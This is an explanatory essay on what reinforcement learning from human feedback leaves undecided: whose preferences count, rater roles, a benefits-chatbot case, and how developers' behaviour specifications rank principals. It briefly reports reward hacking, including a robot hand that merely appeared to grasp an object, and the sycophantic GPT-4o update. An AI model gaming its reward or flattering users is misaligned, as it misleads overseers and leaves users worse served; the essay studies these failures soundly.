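# Who an AI system should be designed for and which purposes it should serve: questions that RLHF leaves unanswered

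## What RLHF decides and what must be decided before it starts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. People compare outputs and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the system to score well on those predictions. The method suits goals that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as a clear explanation or a tactful reply. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the modern version in 2017 with experiments on video games and simulated robots. In 2022, OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a general instruction-following language model, and most of the public first saw its results in ChatGPT later that year.

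RLHF trains a system on people's approval, and it works the same way whoever those people are. Somebody therefore has to decide whose approval should count, what the system is for, and whether the society around it should spend money, time and attention adjusting to it. These decisions are made either before training starts or by default while it runs. The method's short formulas show fairly exactly which questions it leaves open.

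### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers first train a base model to continue text. The resulting model is knowledgeable but hard to talk to. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name and then continues with text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers next train the model on well-written questions and answers, which teaches it to reply to what people ask. RLHF itself comes after this, and Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide it into three steps in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

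The developer first chooses a set of prompts, has the model write two answers to each, and asks a person, called a rater or annotator, which is better. These comparisons serve as training data. Some developers ask for scores or for rankings of longer lists, but paired comparisons are the usual form. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) reports that raters generally work from detailed instructions about which styles or values to put first, and that developers do not always publish how they arrived at those instructions or adjusted for differences between raters.

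Next comes the reward model, which gives each answer a number predicting how much raters would approve of it. Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. To fit the model, the developer adjusts it until it makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

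$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\text{rejected}) - r(x,\text{chosen})}\right)$$

The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows as the rejected answer's score rises relative to the chosen one's.

In the last step the language model writes answers to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the developer did only this, the language model would often drift into nonsense that happens to score well, as Casper and colleagues report from early experiments. So the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

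$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\right)$$

Here π is the model in training, π_start is the model before this step, KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β is the penalty weight. This objective has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

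The target probability of each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by an exponential in that answer's score, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Physicists and statisticians call this a Boltzmann distribution. Casper and colleagues point out that developers choose this target and could choose others.

### A pool of raters that splits 60 to 40

Lambert gives two possible replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. Answer A warmly calls the reaction normal and suggests one quick practice run. Answer B bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. Suppose (the percentages are invented) that 60% of the raters always prefer A, 40% always prefer B, and all of them judge carefully and sincerely.

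The reward model fits this pool best when it predicts a 60% chance of A winning, which under the Bradley-Terry formula requires a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, and the penalty weight is 0.1. The best solution then sets the odds of A against B at *e* to the power 0.405/0.1, or about 58 to 1. The trained model gives the warm answer about 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the other one.

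Much of this comes from the penalty weight, β. With β at 1, the model would give A 60% of the time, matching the pool of raters, and with β at 0.5 it would give A about 69% of the time. Engineers tune β largely to keep training stable and the text readable, but their choice also determines how strongly the model favors what most raters prefer. Probably few of them think of it as a decision about how much power a majority should have.

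If 60% of the pool instead prefer the blunt answer, the gap becomes −0.405 and the trained model gives B about 98% of the time. The loss settles at the same value in both cases, and each reward model agrees with its own raters equally often. An engineer who looked only at the training statistics could not tell the two runs apart, and nothing else in the method determines which pool is right.

The 98% is the optimum of the objective, not a forecast for any product, since real training covers many prompts at once and does not land exactly on the optimum. But disagreement on this scale is ordinary. Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three well-known RLHF projects, measured between raters or between raters and researchers. They add that current techniques treat such differences as noise. The example contains no noise, yet a single undecided rater who picked A six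 times in ten would produce the same data as two groups with fixed, opposing preferences, and therefore the same reward model.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Casper and colleagues describe a case with the same 60/40 split. An evaluator always values one kind of action at 1. He values another kind at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, where he overlooks its merits. He therefore prefers the first kind in 60% of comparisons, even though his own flawed values for the second average 4. Similarly, the data will not show whether the raters who like blunt advice need it badly while the others only mildly prefer warmth.

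### The claim that the method is neutral

Some of the people who set out this approach said which questions they were leaving aside. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, proposed separating what a system should achieve from how it achieves it. A reward model would learn the first from the user's feedback, and reinforcement learning would handle the second. The paper claimed that the approach was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm, the user's preferences, and the legal or social framework", provided that developers could supply enough feedback. It covered only the case of one system and one user, and it left out questions about what it called the "preference payload", "despite their obvious importance": whose preferences a system should follow, how to weigh different users' preferences against each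 other, and when a system should disobey.

This is a strength from an engineering standpoint, because a hospital and a children's publisher can use the same procedure with different raters, without first settling questions of moral philosophy. The agenda also keeps the objective in a separate model, so anyone with access can examine what the system is being trained towards before asking how well it does. People who dislike the result can push for different raters, which would not require new mathematics.

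The same property also creates the gap, because the procedure would run just as smoothly on the approval of a censor's office or a company's sales department. The proviso about enough feedback offers no protection, since in the 60/40 case a million more comparisons from the same pool would only estimate the 0.405 difference more precisely. Lambert and colleagues quote the 2018 claim and conclude that the organisation building an application must specify its ethics and answer for whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them.

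It is also doubtful that the method is as neutral as Leike and colleagues claimed. Lambert and colleagues trace the intellectual history of reward models and find four explicit assumptions underneath them: that human preferences and goals exist, that all of them can take the form of quantities, that a higher reward score means better behaviour, and that reward maximisation problems have optimal solutions. To these they add six presumptions, meaning premises that practitioners rely on without stating them:

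- Finite data is enough to reach optimal solutions in complex environments.
- Preferences that shift with time and context do not spoil the reward model as a target.
- Paired comparisons are an adequate basis for human values.
- One model can represent many people by adding up and comparing their individual utilities.
- The only preferences in the finished model are those in the data that the developer collected.
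- Training extracts those preferences uniformly.

The worked example raises problems for several of these. The evaluator who overlooks good answers is a problem for relying on paired comparisons, and the 40% who lose almost everything are a problem for representing many people in one model. The presumption about collected data fails as soon as the starting odds are uneven. If the starting model favoured the blunt answer by 99 to 1, the same raters and the same penalty weight would yield a model that gives the warm answer only about 37% of the time, even though most of the raters prefer it. Whatever the base model absorbed from its pretraining text also influences the result, and nobody chose how much.

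Scoring preferences with a single number has a respectable theoretical basis. The von Neumann-Morgenstern utility theorem shows that a utility function can represent one agent's preferences if they meet certain conditions of consistency. A pool of raters is not one agent, and Lambert and colleagues doubt that even individual raters meet the conditions, since people's preferences drift and depend on how a screen presents the options. Someone who holds that certain duties can't be traded off against convenience has a more basic objection, because a single scale treats every answer as tradable against every other. The method is therefore open to many ethical positions, but it first converts them to that scale.

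A defender may reply that nobody should expect so much of a training technique. Manning's summary of Lambert's chapter *The Nature of Preferences* makes roughly this argument. It says that RLHF will never be a fully solved problem, but that in practice it deals with manageable matters of style and performance and does not try to settle the full complexity of human values. This seems right about most day-to-day work, and it is a good reason not to blame RLHF for leaving open questions it was not designed to answer. But some choices of style are also choices about how to treat people, such as whether a system soothes an anxious person or tells them to get on with it.

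### For whom, for what, and whether to adapt

The first open question is whose good a system should serve. Those people or groups are its *target beneficiaries*. RLHF defines a role for raters but not for beneficiaries, who may be entirely different people. For example, the raters may be contractors on one continent and the users schoolchildren on another. Other parties include the *deployer*, the business or public body that puts the system into use, and *affected parties*, whose interests the system changes whether or not they use it. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, raise part of this question when they ask who the target of a model's helpfulness is. They also show how easily developers can leave the answer to chance. In a 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, researchers at Anthropic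 wrote that they mostly let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". That was reasonable for a study of training techniques, but it left the definitions to whoever took the job.

RLHF also leaves open what the system is for. A system's *intended purpose* is the use its developer or deployer says it is made for, as opposed to the uses people find for it. Purposes enter RLHF through the prompts. Lambert describes the final stage as starting from prompts representative of the tasks the model should be good at, so somebody has already chosen those tasks. A rater who sees two answers to a pupil's question may say which is better tutoring, but that comparison doesn't settle whether the model should be tutoring children, or whether it should do that before something else. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues think the difficulty is worse for general-purpose models, which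 lack clear boundaries to their intended and safe use. They argue for smaller models with limited purposes, though RLHF can train either kind.

The third question concerns *societal adaptation*, the changes that people and institutions make to their practices, infrastructure or laws because an AI system exists. A school may redesign its examinations because pupils have chatbots, and a court may hire staff to check filings for invented precedents. Both take money and attention that could have gone elsewhere. RLHF is further from answering this question than either of the other two, because raters only compare one output with another and never see an option that amounts to leaving the school as it was. A system could therefore win every comparison and still not be worth the changes it requires.

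These questions are partly independent. Two people may agree that a tutoring system should serve pupils and teach them algebra, but disagree about whether the school should rebuild its timetable around the system. If nobody asks one of these questions, the raters a company happens to hire, the prompts it happens to have, and the habits people form around its product will still produce some answer.

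### Which failures better engineering could remove

RLHF also fails in ways that have nothing to do with whose values count. The best known is *reward hacking*, in which a system finds outputs that score well on the reward model but that nobody wanted. Casper and colleagues recount a related experiment in which researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object using feedback from people who saw only flat images. The hand learned to place itself in the viewers' line of sight, where it appeared to be reaching the object. Everyone involved agreed about what the hand should do, so a better view would have helped and a perfect measure of success would have removed the problem.

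As a rough test, the problems that somebody has to decide rather than repair are those that would remain if the reward model predicted its raters' considered judgments without error and training found the exact optimum. The robotic hand would then grasp the object, and nonsense would no longer score well. But the 60/40 split would remain, and perfect prediction would only make the 98% more exact.

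Casper and colleagues draw a different distinction, which readers sometimes confuse with this one. They call a problem *tractable* if better methods could address it within RLHF, and *fundamental* if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. They label 13 of the 23 problems they survey tractable and 10 fundamental, and warn that the distinction is soft. They count reward hacking as fundamental because an imperfect reward model always leaves room for it. The other fundamental problems they list include the fact that human evaluators can be misled and the tendency of optimal agents to seek power. These problems limit what RLHF can do once everyone has agreed what they want from it.

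Only one of the ten, that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, is squarely about people who want different things. Casper and colleagues explain the label briefly, calling the point trivial and a limitation of AI alignment in general more than of RLHF in particular. If they are right, and the worked example gives no reason to doubt it, replacing RLHF with a better technique would not remove the first question. They mention algorithms that model raters separately or combine their judgments in more sophisticated ways, but hold that none of these can align one system with groups whose views conflict. For help in judging whether a given way of combining preferences is acceptable, they look to social choice theory, the formal study of voting and other collective decisions.

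Casper and colleagues class the difficulty of selecting representative raters as tractable, and they expect better selection and training of evaluators to address it. Better recruitment will make the pool of raters match a stated population more closely. But someone must first decide whether that population should be a country's adults, a product's paying customers or the people the product affects, and better recruitment can't settle that question.

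### What newer training methods change

The training described so far is that of 2022. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of *post-training*, which covers all the methods developers apply after a model has finished learning from bulk text. Four developments matter most here.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in May 2023, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparison data. It spread widely after a few successful open models late that year. Lambert describes it as solving the same optimisation problem with fewer components. On the 60/40 pool, with the same starting odds and penalty weight, its optimum is also 98%. Removing the reward model may make the first question harder to examine, because, as Lambert and colleagues noted early on, it makes the encoding of values more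 opaque. They noted that it may also reduce errors by shortening the process.

AI feedback replaces human raters with a language model. The developer gives the model instructions and two candidate texts, and uses its choice as training data. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues report an estimate that this costs about a tenth as much as human annotation, which explains much of its appeal. They also quote an instruction from Anthropic's early work on the method, which asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say". Whoever writes such an instruction takes over much of the influence that the raters had. Casper and colleagues similarly note that people control the prompts and that the judging model learned from human text. Replacing human raters can also change the judgments. In the experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, AI judgments differed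 from human ones in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases.

The largest shift is towards rewards based on answers that a program can check, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For example, a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, without a human rater. Lambert and his collaborators coined the name in autumn 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous with its R1 model. Lambert now counts it among the main areas of innovation in post-training. The amount of computation involved has grown quickly. DeepSeek used about 147,000 hours of processor time on reinforcement learning for R1, roughly 5% of what it used to train the underlying model. By 2026, a single experimental run can take between 10,000 and 100,000 hours.

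This removes the disagreement for some tasks. People who disagree about whether the warm or the blunt reply is better can agree that an equation has the solution 17. But agreeing that an answer is correct doesn't settle who should have a machine that produces such answers or what they should use it for. This kind of training may also affect which purposes systems end up serving. If training improves systems fastest where a program can check the work, developers have a reason to favour those tasks, and systems could become very good at them without anyone having argued that they are what people most need. This is a conjecture about incentives, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

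The last of the four developments, the behaviour specification, is the only one that can state an answer outright. It is a document, which some developers call a constitution or a model spec, that sets out how a model should act and whose instructions take priority. It can name the people a system should serve and rule purposes in or out. Readers can quote it and object to it, which they cannot do with a pool of anonymous comparisons. But whoever writes the document still chooses the answer, and training a model to follow a specification is not evidence that the specification is good. A specification also cannot determine what a school or court should spend on adjusting to the model.

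## Who a system is for: raters, users, customers and people affected

Raters' comparisons cannot name the people a system should serve, as a behaviour specification can. The usual phrase for what the comparisons contain, "human preferences", lumps together at least six groups. They include raters, deployers and affected parties, as well as the *users*, who talk to the finished system; the *developer*, which trains the underlying model; and *the public*, the political community that makes the laws governing the system and sometimes pays for it through taxes. One person can belong to several of these groups.

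### A chatbot for people claiming housing benefit

Suppose a government agency buys a chatbot to advise people about housing benefit. The chatbot runs on a general-purpose model from a large AI company. A woman whose employer has cut her hours asks it whether she can get help with her rent. Her income is slightly above the standard limit, but the law allows exceptions for people whose income has just fallen, if they can prove it and an official agrees.

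The system could give three replies. The short reply correctly states that her income is above the standard limit. The full reply adds the exception, lists the documents she would need and warns that officials turn down many such claims. The warm reply expresses sympathy, assures her that she sounds eligible and encourages her to apply.

| Role | In this case | What they have at stake |
|---|---|---|
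| Rater | A contractor who has never read the benefit rules | Pay, and keeping the job |
| User | The woman asking | Her rent, and weeks of effort if the claim is hopeless |
| Deployer | The agency | Its budget, its phone queues, complaints |
| Developer | The AI company | The contract and its reputation |
| Affected parties | Her children, her landlord, other claimants, the officials who decide claims | A home, rent, waiting times, workload |
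| The public | Voters and taxpayers | Money reaching the people the law entitles, at a reasonable cost |

The contractor will probably pick the warm reply, which is easy to follow. The woman may like it best too, but the full reply serves her better, because she needs the documents and an honest idea of her chances. An agency short of money and staff has a reason to prefer the short reply, because every claim under the exception needs a human decision, which takes officials' time and makes other claimants wait longer. Voters, through their legislature, created the exception and presumably meant people to use it, though they also pay for it. The AI company has no particular interest in housing benefit and mostly wants the agency to renew its contract. Nobody here is acting in bad faith, and a developer who promised to train the chatbot on "human preferences" could keep that promise by training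 it to give any of the three replies.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) makes the general point with a framework from economics, in which a *principal* delegates a task to an *agent*. Problems arise when the agent has different goals from the principal or knows things that the principal doesn't. LaCroix treats the AI system as the agent and argues that it usually has many principals, including developers, companies, users and the people its outputs affect. Such a system can perform almost perfectly and be almost perfectly transparent, yet remain misaligned because it pursues one group's goals to the detriment of another's. LaCroix would therefore ask whether a system is aligned enough, and also "for whom, and at what cost".

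The word "principal" fits some of the six better than others, though. The agency delegated a task to the chatbot, and so, in a small way, did the woman when she asked her question. Her landlord and the other claimants have interests at stake, but they delegated nothing and have no instructions to give. When a developer ranks people by whose instructions count, the ranking has no natural place for someone who never speaks to the system.

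### Three jobs a rater might be doing

Raters influence training more directly than users or affected parties do, yet developers seldom explain what they want raters' judgments for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may *extend* the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to review. They may supply *evidence*, for example about whether an answer is true. Or they may exercise *authority*, deciding how a system should behave because they stand in for a wider population. Coyne finds all three roles in the research literature, where researchers generally neither defend their choice of role nor notice that they have made one.

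If raters are meant to extend the developer's judgment, the developer should recruit people who will judge as its own staff would, and it can overrule them when they don't. OpenAI's InstructGPT project worked this way in 2022. Its researchers said "we are aligning to our preferences", and by proxy to OpenAI's. They wrote the raters' instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and chose raters using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own judgments. Under this approach, disagreement with the developer is treated as an error. If the developer wants the full reply and a rater picks the warm one, the developer should correct the rater or rewrite the instructions.

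A developer who wants evidence about facts needs knowledgeable raters. Whether the woman might qualify is a matter of law, so the developer should ask caseworkers and welfare lawyers. Having more raters can make up for some lack of expertise, as Condorcet's jury theorem shows. If each of 11 raters independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 raters it is right about 98% of the time. But if the rules are so confusing that each rater has only a 40% chance of being right, adding raters makes the majority less reliable, and the majority of 101 raters is right about 2% of the time. When raters disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also agree because they have all made the same mistake.

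Raters can also supply evidence about what a community thinks. For example, whether a phrase insults people on benefits depends largely on how people hear it. To find out, the developer needs a representative sample of raters, or raters who are unusually good at judging what others feel. If 40% of them find the phrase insulting, that split is the finding, and a developer that records only the majority verdict loses much of what it set out to learn.

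Raters have authority only if they are selected at random or to be representative, because a lone contractor has no standing to decide for anyone else. Coyne compares a group selected this way to a "mini-legislature" and adds that the developer probably also has to consent to its authority. Disagreement within the group is ordinary political disagreement, and a fair rule for settling it still has to be found. A developer cannot remove raters for disagreeing with its staff, any more than a government can dismiss legislators for voting against it.

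A sceptic will object that the company still hires these raters and writes their questions. Coyne answers that governments also create independent agencies and then don't interfere with them. The comparison holds only if the company doesn't interfere either. If it can repeat the exercise next month with different raters, it has given up little control.

A 60 to 40 split among raters can mean at least four things. The 40% may have misunderstood what the developer wanted, made a factual mistake, reported a real minority view, or lost a vote. The standard reward model fits the same score gap in every case.

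The wording of a task can influence which role raters take on. In Coyne's examples, "Which best fits company policy?" suggests extension, and asking whether most people would find something offensive suggests evidence. Asking whether the system should be able to produce an output at all invites raters to decide for themselves.

Some combinations of these jobs are coherent. If a developer wants its system to follow community standards, extending its judgment means recruiting people who know those standards. Evidence and authority can also go together, as they do in a jury. People have reason to accept its verdicts both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. But Coyne calls the combination of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent", because screening raters for agreement with the developer destroys the independence their authority depends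 on. A company that advertises independent raters but controls their answers can also appear to have passed on responsibility for harmful outputs, though it has kept nearly all of it.

Coyne mainly recommends that developers collect judgments about factual accuracy, offensiveness, style and political controversy separately, from different people and under different rules, rather than look for one procedure that suits everything. For the benefits chatbot, lawyers would check the eligibility rules and a sample of the population would judge whether the wording is insulting. A representative body seems better suited to decide whether the chatbot should volunteer exceptions that cost public money. Coyne acknowledges that this leaves open how much weight each set of judgments should get, and observes that a single reward score already contains an unstated weighting.

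The advice on style is less convincing. Coyne thinks developers may generally decide on tone themselves, because their property rights and reputation are at stake and outsiders have no standing. That is plausible for a company's own chat product, but people who depend on a public agency have some claim on how it speaks to them, even if an AI company owns the model the agency uses.

### What developers have disclosed about raters

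OpenAI and Anthropic both published some information about their raters in 2022, which Casper and colleagues summarised a year later. Roughly half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. Among Anthropic's raters, 68% were white. These figures are four years old and describe particular research projects, so they are poor evidence of who rates outputs today.

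How much the raters' backgrounds mattered depends on their job. Under extension, Coyne argues, worries about representativeness are misplaced because the raters are standing in for the designers. OpenAI's 75% agreement cut-off is probably better evidence of whose values went into InstructGPT than its raters' nationality. Anthropic's researchers chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, without filtering for agreement. They banned a few whose work was very poor and hoped that "the wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. Because these raters had more freedom to interpret the task, their backgrounds could affect the result more.

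Later demographic disclosures do not necessarily describe raters. OpenAI released a dataset and a demographic appendix with *Collective alignment* (2025), covering more than 1,000 people around the world. The appendix describes people who took part in a survey about how models should behave, not OpenAI's rating workforce. OpenAI compared the survey responses with its Model Spec, the company's public behaviour specification.

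A table of contractors would now describe only part of the feedback, because language models supply some of the judgments and OpenAI has also trained on ratings from people using ChatGPT. To help outsiders judge whose values went into a model, a company would have to disclose every source of feedback, what it wanted from each group, and what it did when people disagreed.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

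Much of this feedback concerns whether a model is helpful, honest and harmless, three standards that Anthropic made familiar. Few people would object to any of them, but Coyne argues that none is a single quality. Researchers have divided helpfulness alone into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and raters can sincerely disagree about how to trade these off.

The short reply to the woman is honest in the narrow sense that its one statement is true, but it may leave her falsely believing that she has no chance. Of the three replies, the full one helps her most, though it may be the least useful to the agency. Whether it harms anyone depends on whether longer waits for other claimants count as harm.

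In 2022, OpenAI instructed raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could read this as asking them to apply company policy, their own understanding of the words, or the standards of their community. Coyne suspects that raters differ in which of these they apply, and that this may partly explain why agreement between them is often low. If so, some of the disagreement that developers treat as noise comes from raters interpreting the instructions differently.

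More precise rules help, but people can still disagree about what the rules should be. In a 2022 project, DeepMind's researchers asked raters about specific rules, including "Do not offer financial advice". A rater can apply this far more consistently than "be harmless". On a benefits chatbot, it could also forbid the full reply, since advising someone to claim money comes close to financial advice. A precise rule contains more of its author's judgment than a vague word does, and the author may never have considered cases like housing benefit.

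OpenAI similarly writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the meaning of "helpful and safe" depends heavily on context and on value-laden decisions, which greater intelligence alone will not settle. The company gives this as a reason for publishing detailed rules, which people can dispute one by one. Detailed rules are a fair answer to the complaint about vagueness, but who writes them then matters more, because raters and models have less room to interpret them.

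### Whose instructions come first

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the current Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, as guidance for situations that instructions do not explicitly address. The Spec is based on faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them".

When people want different things, a *chain of command* determines whose instructions apply. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both sets of limits. OpenAI's "developers" are the customers who build products on its models, including the body called the deployer here. The agency could therefore restrict its chatbot to housing benefit, and the woman could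 ask for simpler language but could not lift the restriction.

Each rule in the Spec also has a level of authority. Customers and users cannot override the highest rules, which are mostly prohibitions. Users can change some defaults only by asking explicitly, while the model may adjust others, such as tone, from context. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the new text with the previous version and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". One difference was that OpenAI had moved its principle on controlling side effects, which are often how a system affects people who never use it, from the top level down to the user level. Thezvi regretted this change.

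People who are affected by a system but don't instruct it have no rank in OpenAI's chain of command, which ranks sources of instructions. OpenAI protects them through two of the five values in the new Spec, harm minimisation and *care*. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Third parties also appear in OpenAI's list of risks, as people who might try to manipulate the model. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) called the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers", but it already had a principle of minimising harm. The newer wording therefore gives affected people more explicit attention without giving them a say.

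In March 2026, OpenAI explained why it does not simply tell its models to do what is best for everyone. It described benefiting humanity as the company's goal and not one that models should pursue on their own. It argued that if models obeyed only the instructions it considered socially beneficial, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Most people would probably not want a chatbot that ignored them in the name of humanity. But this approach gives other people less protection when their interests conflict with the deployer's wishes. Unless the agency's instruction crosses a protected boundary, the model follows it, and the landlord and the other claimants must rely on the agency to consider them.

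Anthropic introduced its equivalent document, a constitution for its Claude models, in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). The version published that January ranks Anthropic first in trust, then *operators* (roughly, deployers), then users. The order is not strict, and operators cannot remove certain protections for users. For example, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, even if it does not explain why, so that they can look elsewhere. If the agency told a Claude-based chatbot not to discuss exceptions, the woman should at least learn that she needs to ask someone else. Again, the model should consider the interests of people outside the conversation but does not have to follow their instructions.

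The two rankings are therefore broadly similar, with the companies first, their customers second and users third. The documents differ more in how they guide the model. In thezvi's comparison, OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. OpenAI wrote in March that it writes the Spec mainly for people, whereas Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is "written with Claude as its primary audience". A claimants' organisation challenging a particular behaviour would probably find a rule easier to cite than a description of good character, although the constitution may guide the model better in cases no rule covers.

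Neither ranking guarantees that a model will follow it. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may depart from its constitution.

Some protection for affected people comes instead from AI companies' rules for customers. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* covers Anthropic's usage policy that took effect on 12 November 2026. The policy requires qualified human oversight of decisions affecting people's finances, legal rights, livelihoods or essential services, and customers must tell those people that they are using AI. An agency that used Claude to decide claims would clearly fall under this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a chatbot that only gives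 advice, even though bad advice can keep a person from claiming at all.

### What users approve of and what benefits them

A chatbot is most obviously for its users, and the simplest way to find out whether it benefits them is to ask. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered and agreed with people so excessively that the company withdrew it the same month. AI researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*. OpenAI had already told its models to avoid it. In February 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that the company wanted models to behave like "a firm sounding board", not "a sponge that doles out praise".

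*SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, quotes OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong. The company had tried to make better use of user feedback, partly through "an additional reward signal" based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It acknowledged that such changes had made the model more sycophantic, even though the Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

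These ratings came from users themselves, not from contractors guessing what users would like. The episode shows that a developer can listen to its own users and still train a model that it considers bad for them. That is a reason to doubt that developers could solve the problem of unrepresentative raters by going straight to users. It doesn't show that user feedback is worthless, since the ratings were only one of several changes that OpenAI named.

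One reason is that users can rate a reply before they see its consequences. The woman asking about her rent might well give the warm reply a thumbs-up within seconds. If an official refuses her claim six weeks later because she sent no documents, nobody asks her to change the rating.

In the case of flattery, the ratings probably just measured user approval badly. People who knew that a model praised everything would stop valuing its praise, so their informed approval would still be a good guide. Informed approval is harder to use when users don't know what they are missing. If the woman gets a polite version of the short reply, she may be quite satisfied with it, because she has never heard of the exception. She would prefer the full reply if she knew more, but a rating button can't record that. Somebody has to predict it, and that person may be wrong or have motives of their own.

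OpenAI tries to address this in its current Spec. In passages that thezvi quotes, it criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should raise facts or consequences that the user may have overlooked, then leave the decision to the user. For example, it might suggest that a person will regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision the person has already made. In the woman's case, this favours the full reply, which would tell her about the exception and the odds and let her decide whether to apply.

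Cases are harder when a user's own wishes conflict over time. Suppose someone tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rule, as thezvi describes it, the model checks first but places the order if the user explicitly overrides the earlier instruction. Thezvi thinks people should be able to make such instructions more binding. Either rule favours what the user wants at one time over what they want at another, so a developer can't choose between them just by aiming to "serve the user".

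Personalisation creates a related problem, since a model that remembers what people like can flatter them more precisely. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes OpenAI's limits on this. A model comparing job offers may use the person's earlier remark that they value predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets them correct it. Users may also explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not infer that they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

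Publishing these rules has not been enough to make models follow them fully. On the day OpenAI released the new Spec, it changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to "reduce overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The change applied to signed-out users and those on the Free and Go plans. For Plus and Pro subscribers, it affected only the model that ChatGPT can switch to once they reach their usage limits.

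### Building for whoever pays

Critics often say that AI companies will design systems for whoever pays them, because they need revenue. In the benefits case, the agency pays. If phone queues shrink but claimants get worse answers, the agency may be pleased and renew its contract, and the developer has little commercial reason to investigate further. With consumer subscriptions, the user is also the customer, but the company may still be tempted to offer what keeps people subscribing rather than what is good for them. People who are affected by a system but neither buy nor use it have no part in either transaction.

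In its March account, OpenAI said it intends to optimise responses for user benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the product that does users no good. This public commitment is useful because critics can hold the company to it. But the financial incentive remains, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company made a model friendlier because it judged this to be in users' interests or because it hoped to keep their subscriptions. The commitment also covers only users, not other people the system affects.

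The reply that paying users are a reasonable guide to benefit is stronger than critics often allow. People who spend their own money on a tool every month usually have some idea whether it helps them, and they can cancel if it doesn't. Payment also reflects how much people care, which RLHF comparisons leave out. A translator who depends on a system may pay for the expensive plan, while someone who finds it mildly amusing will not. A committee choosing beneficiaries on everyone's behalf could easily overlook needs that customers make obvious by paying.

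This works best when the person paying also uses the system, can recognise a bad answer, can switch to another one, and bears most of the consequences. A programmer who subscribes to a coding assistant comes close, because they usually find out fairly soon if the code fails and can try a competitor. Even then, the people who later rely on the software had no part in the purchase.

The woman asking about her rent, by contrast, did not buy the chatbot, cannot take her claim to a rival agency, and may never discover that an answer was incomplete. A bad answer harms her and her children. How much people pay depends on what they can afford as well as how much they care, so poor households' low spending on AI systems is weak evidence that they would gain little from them.

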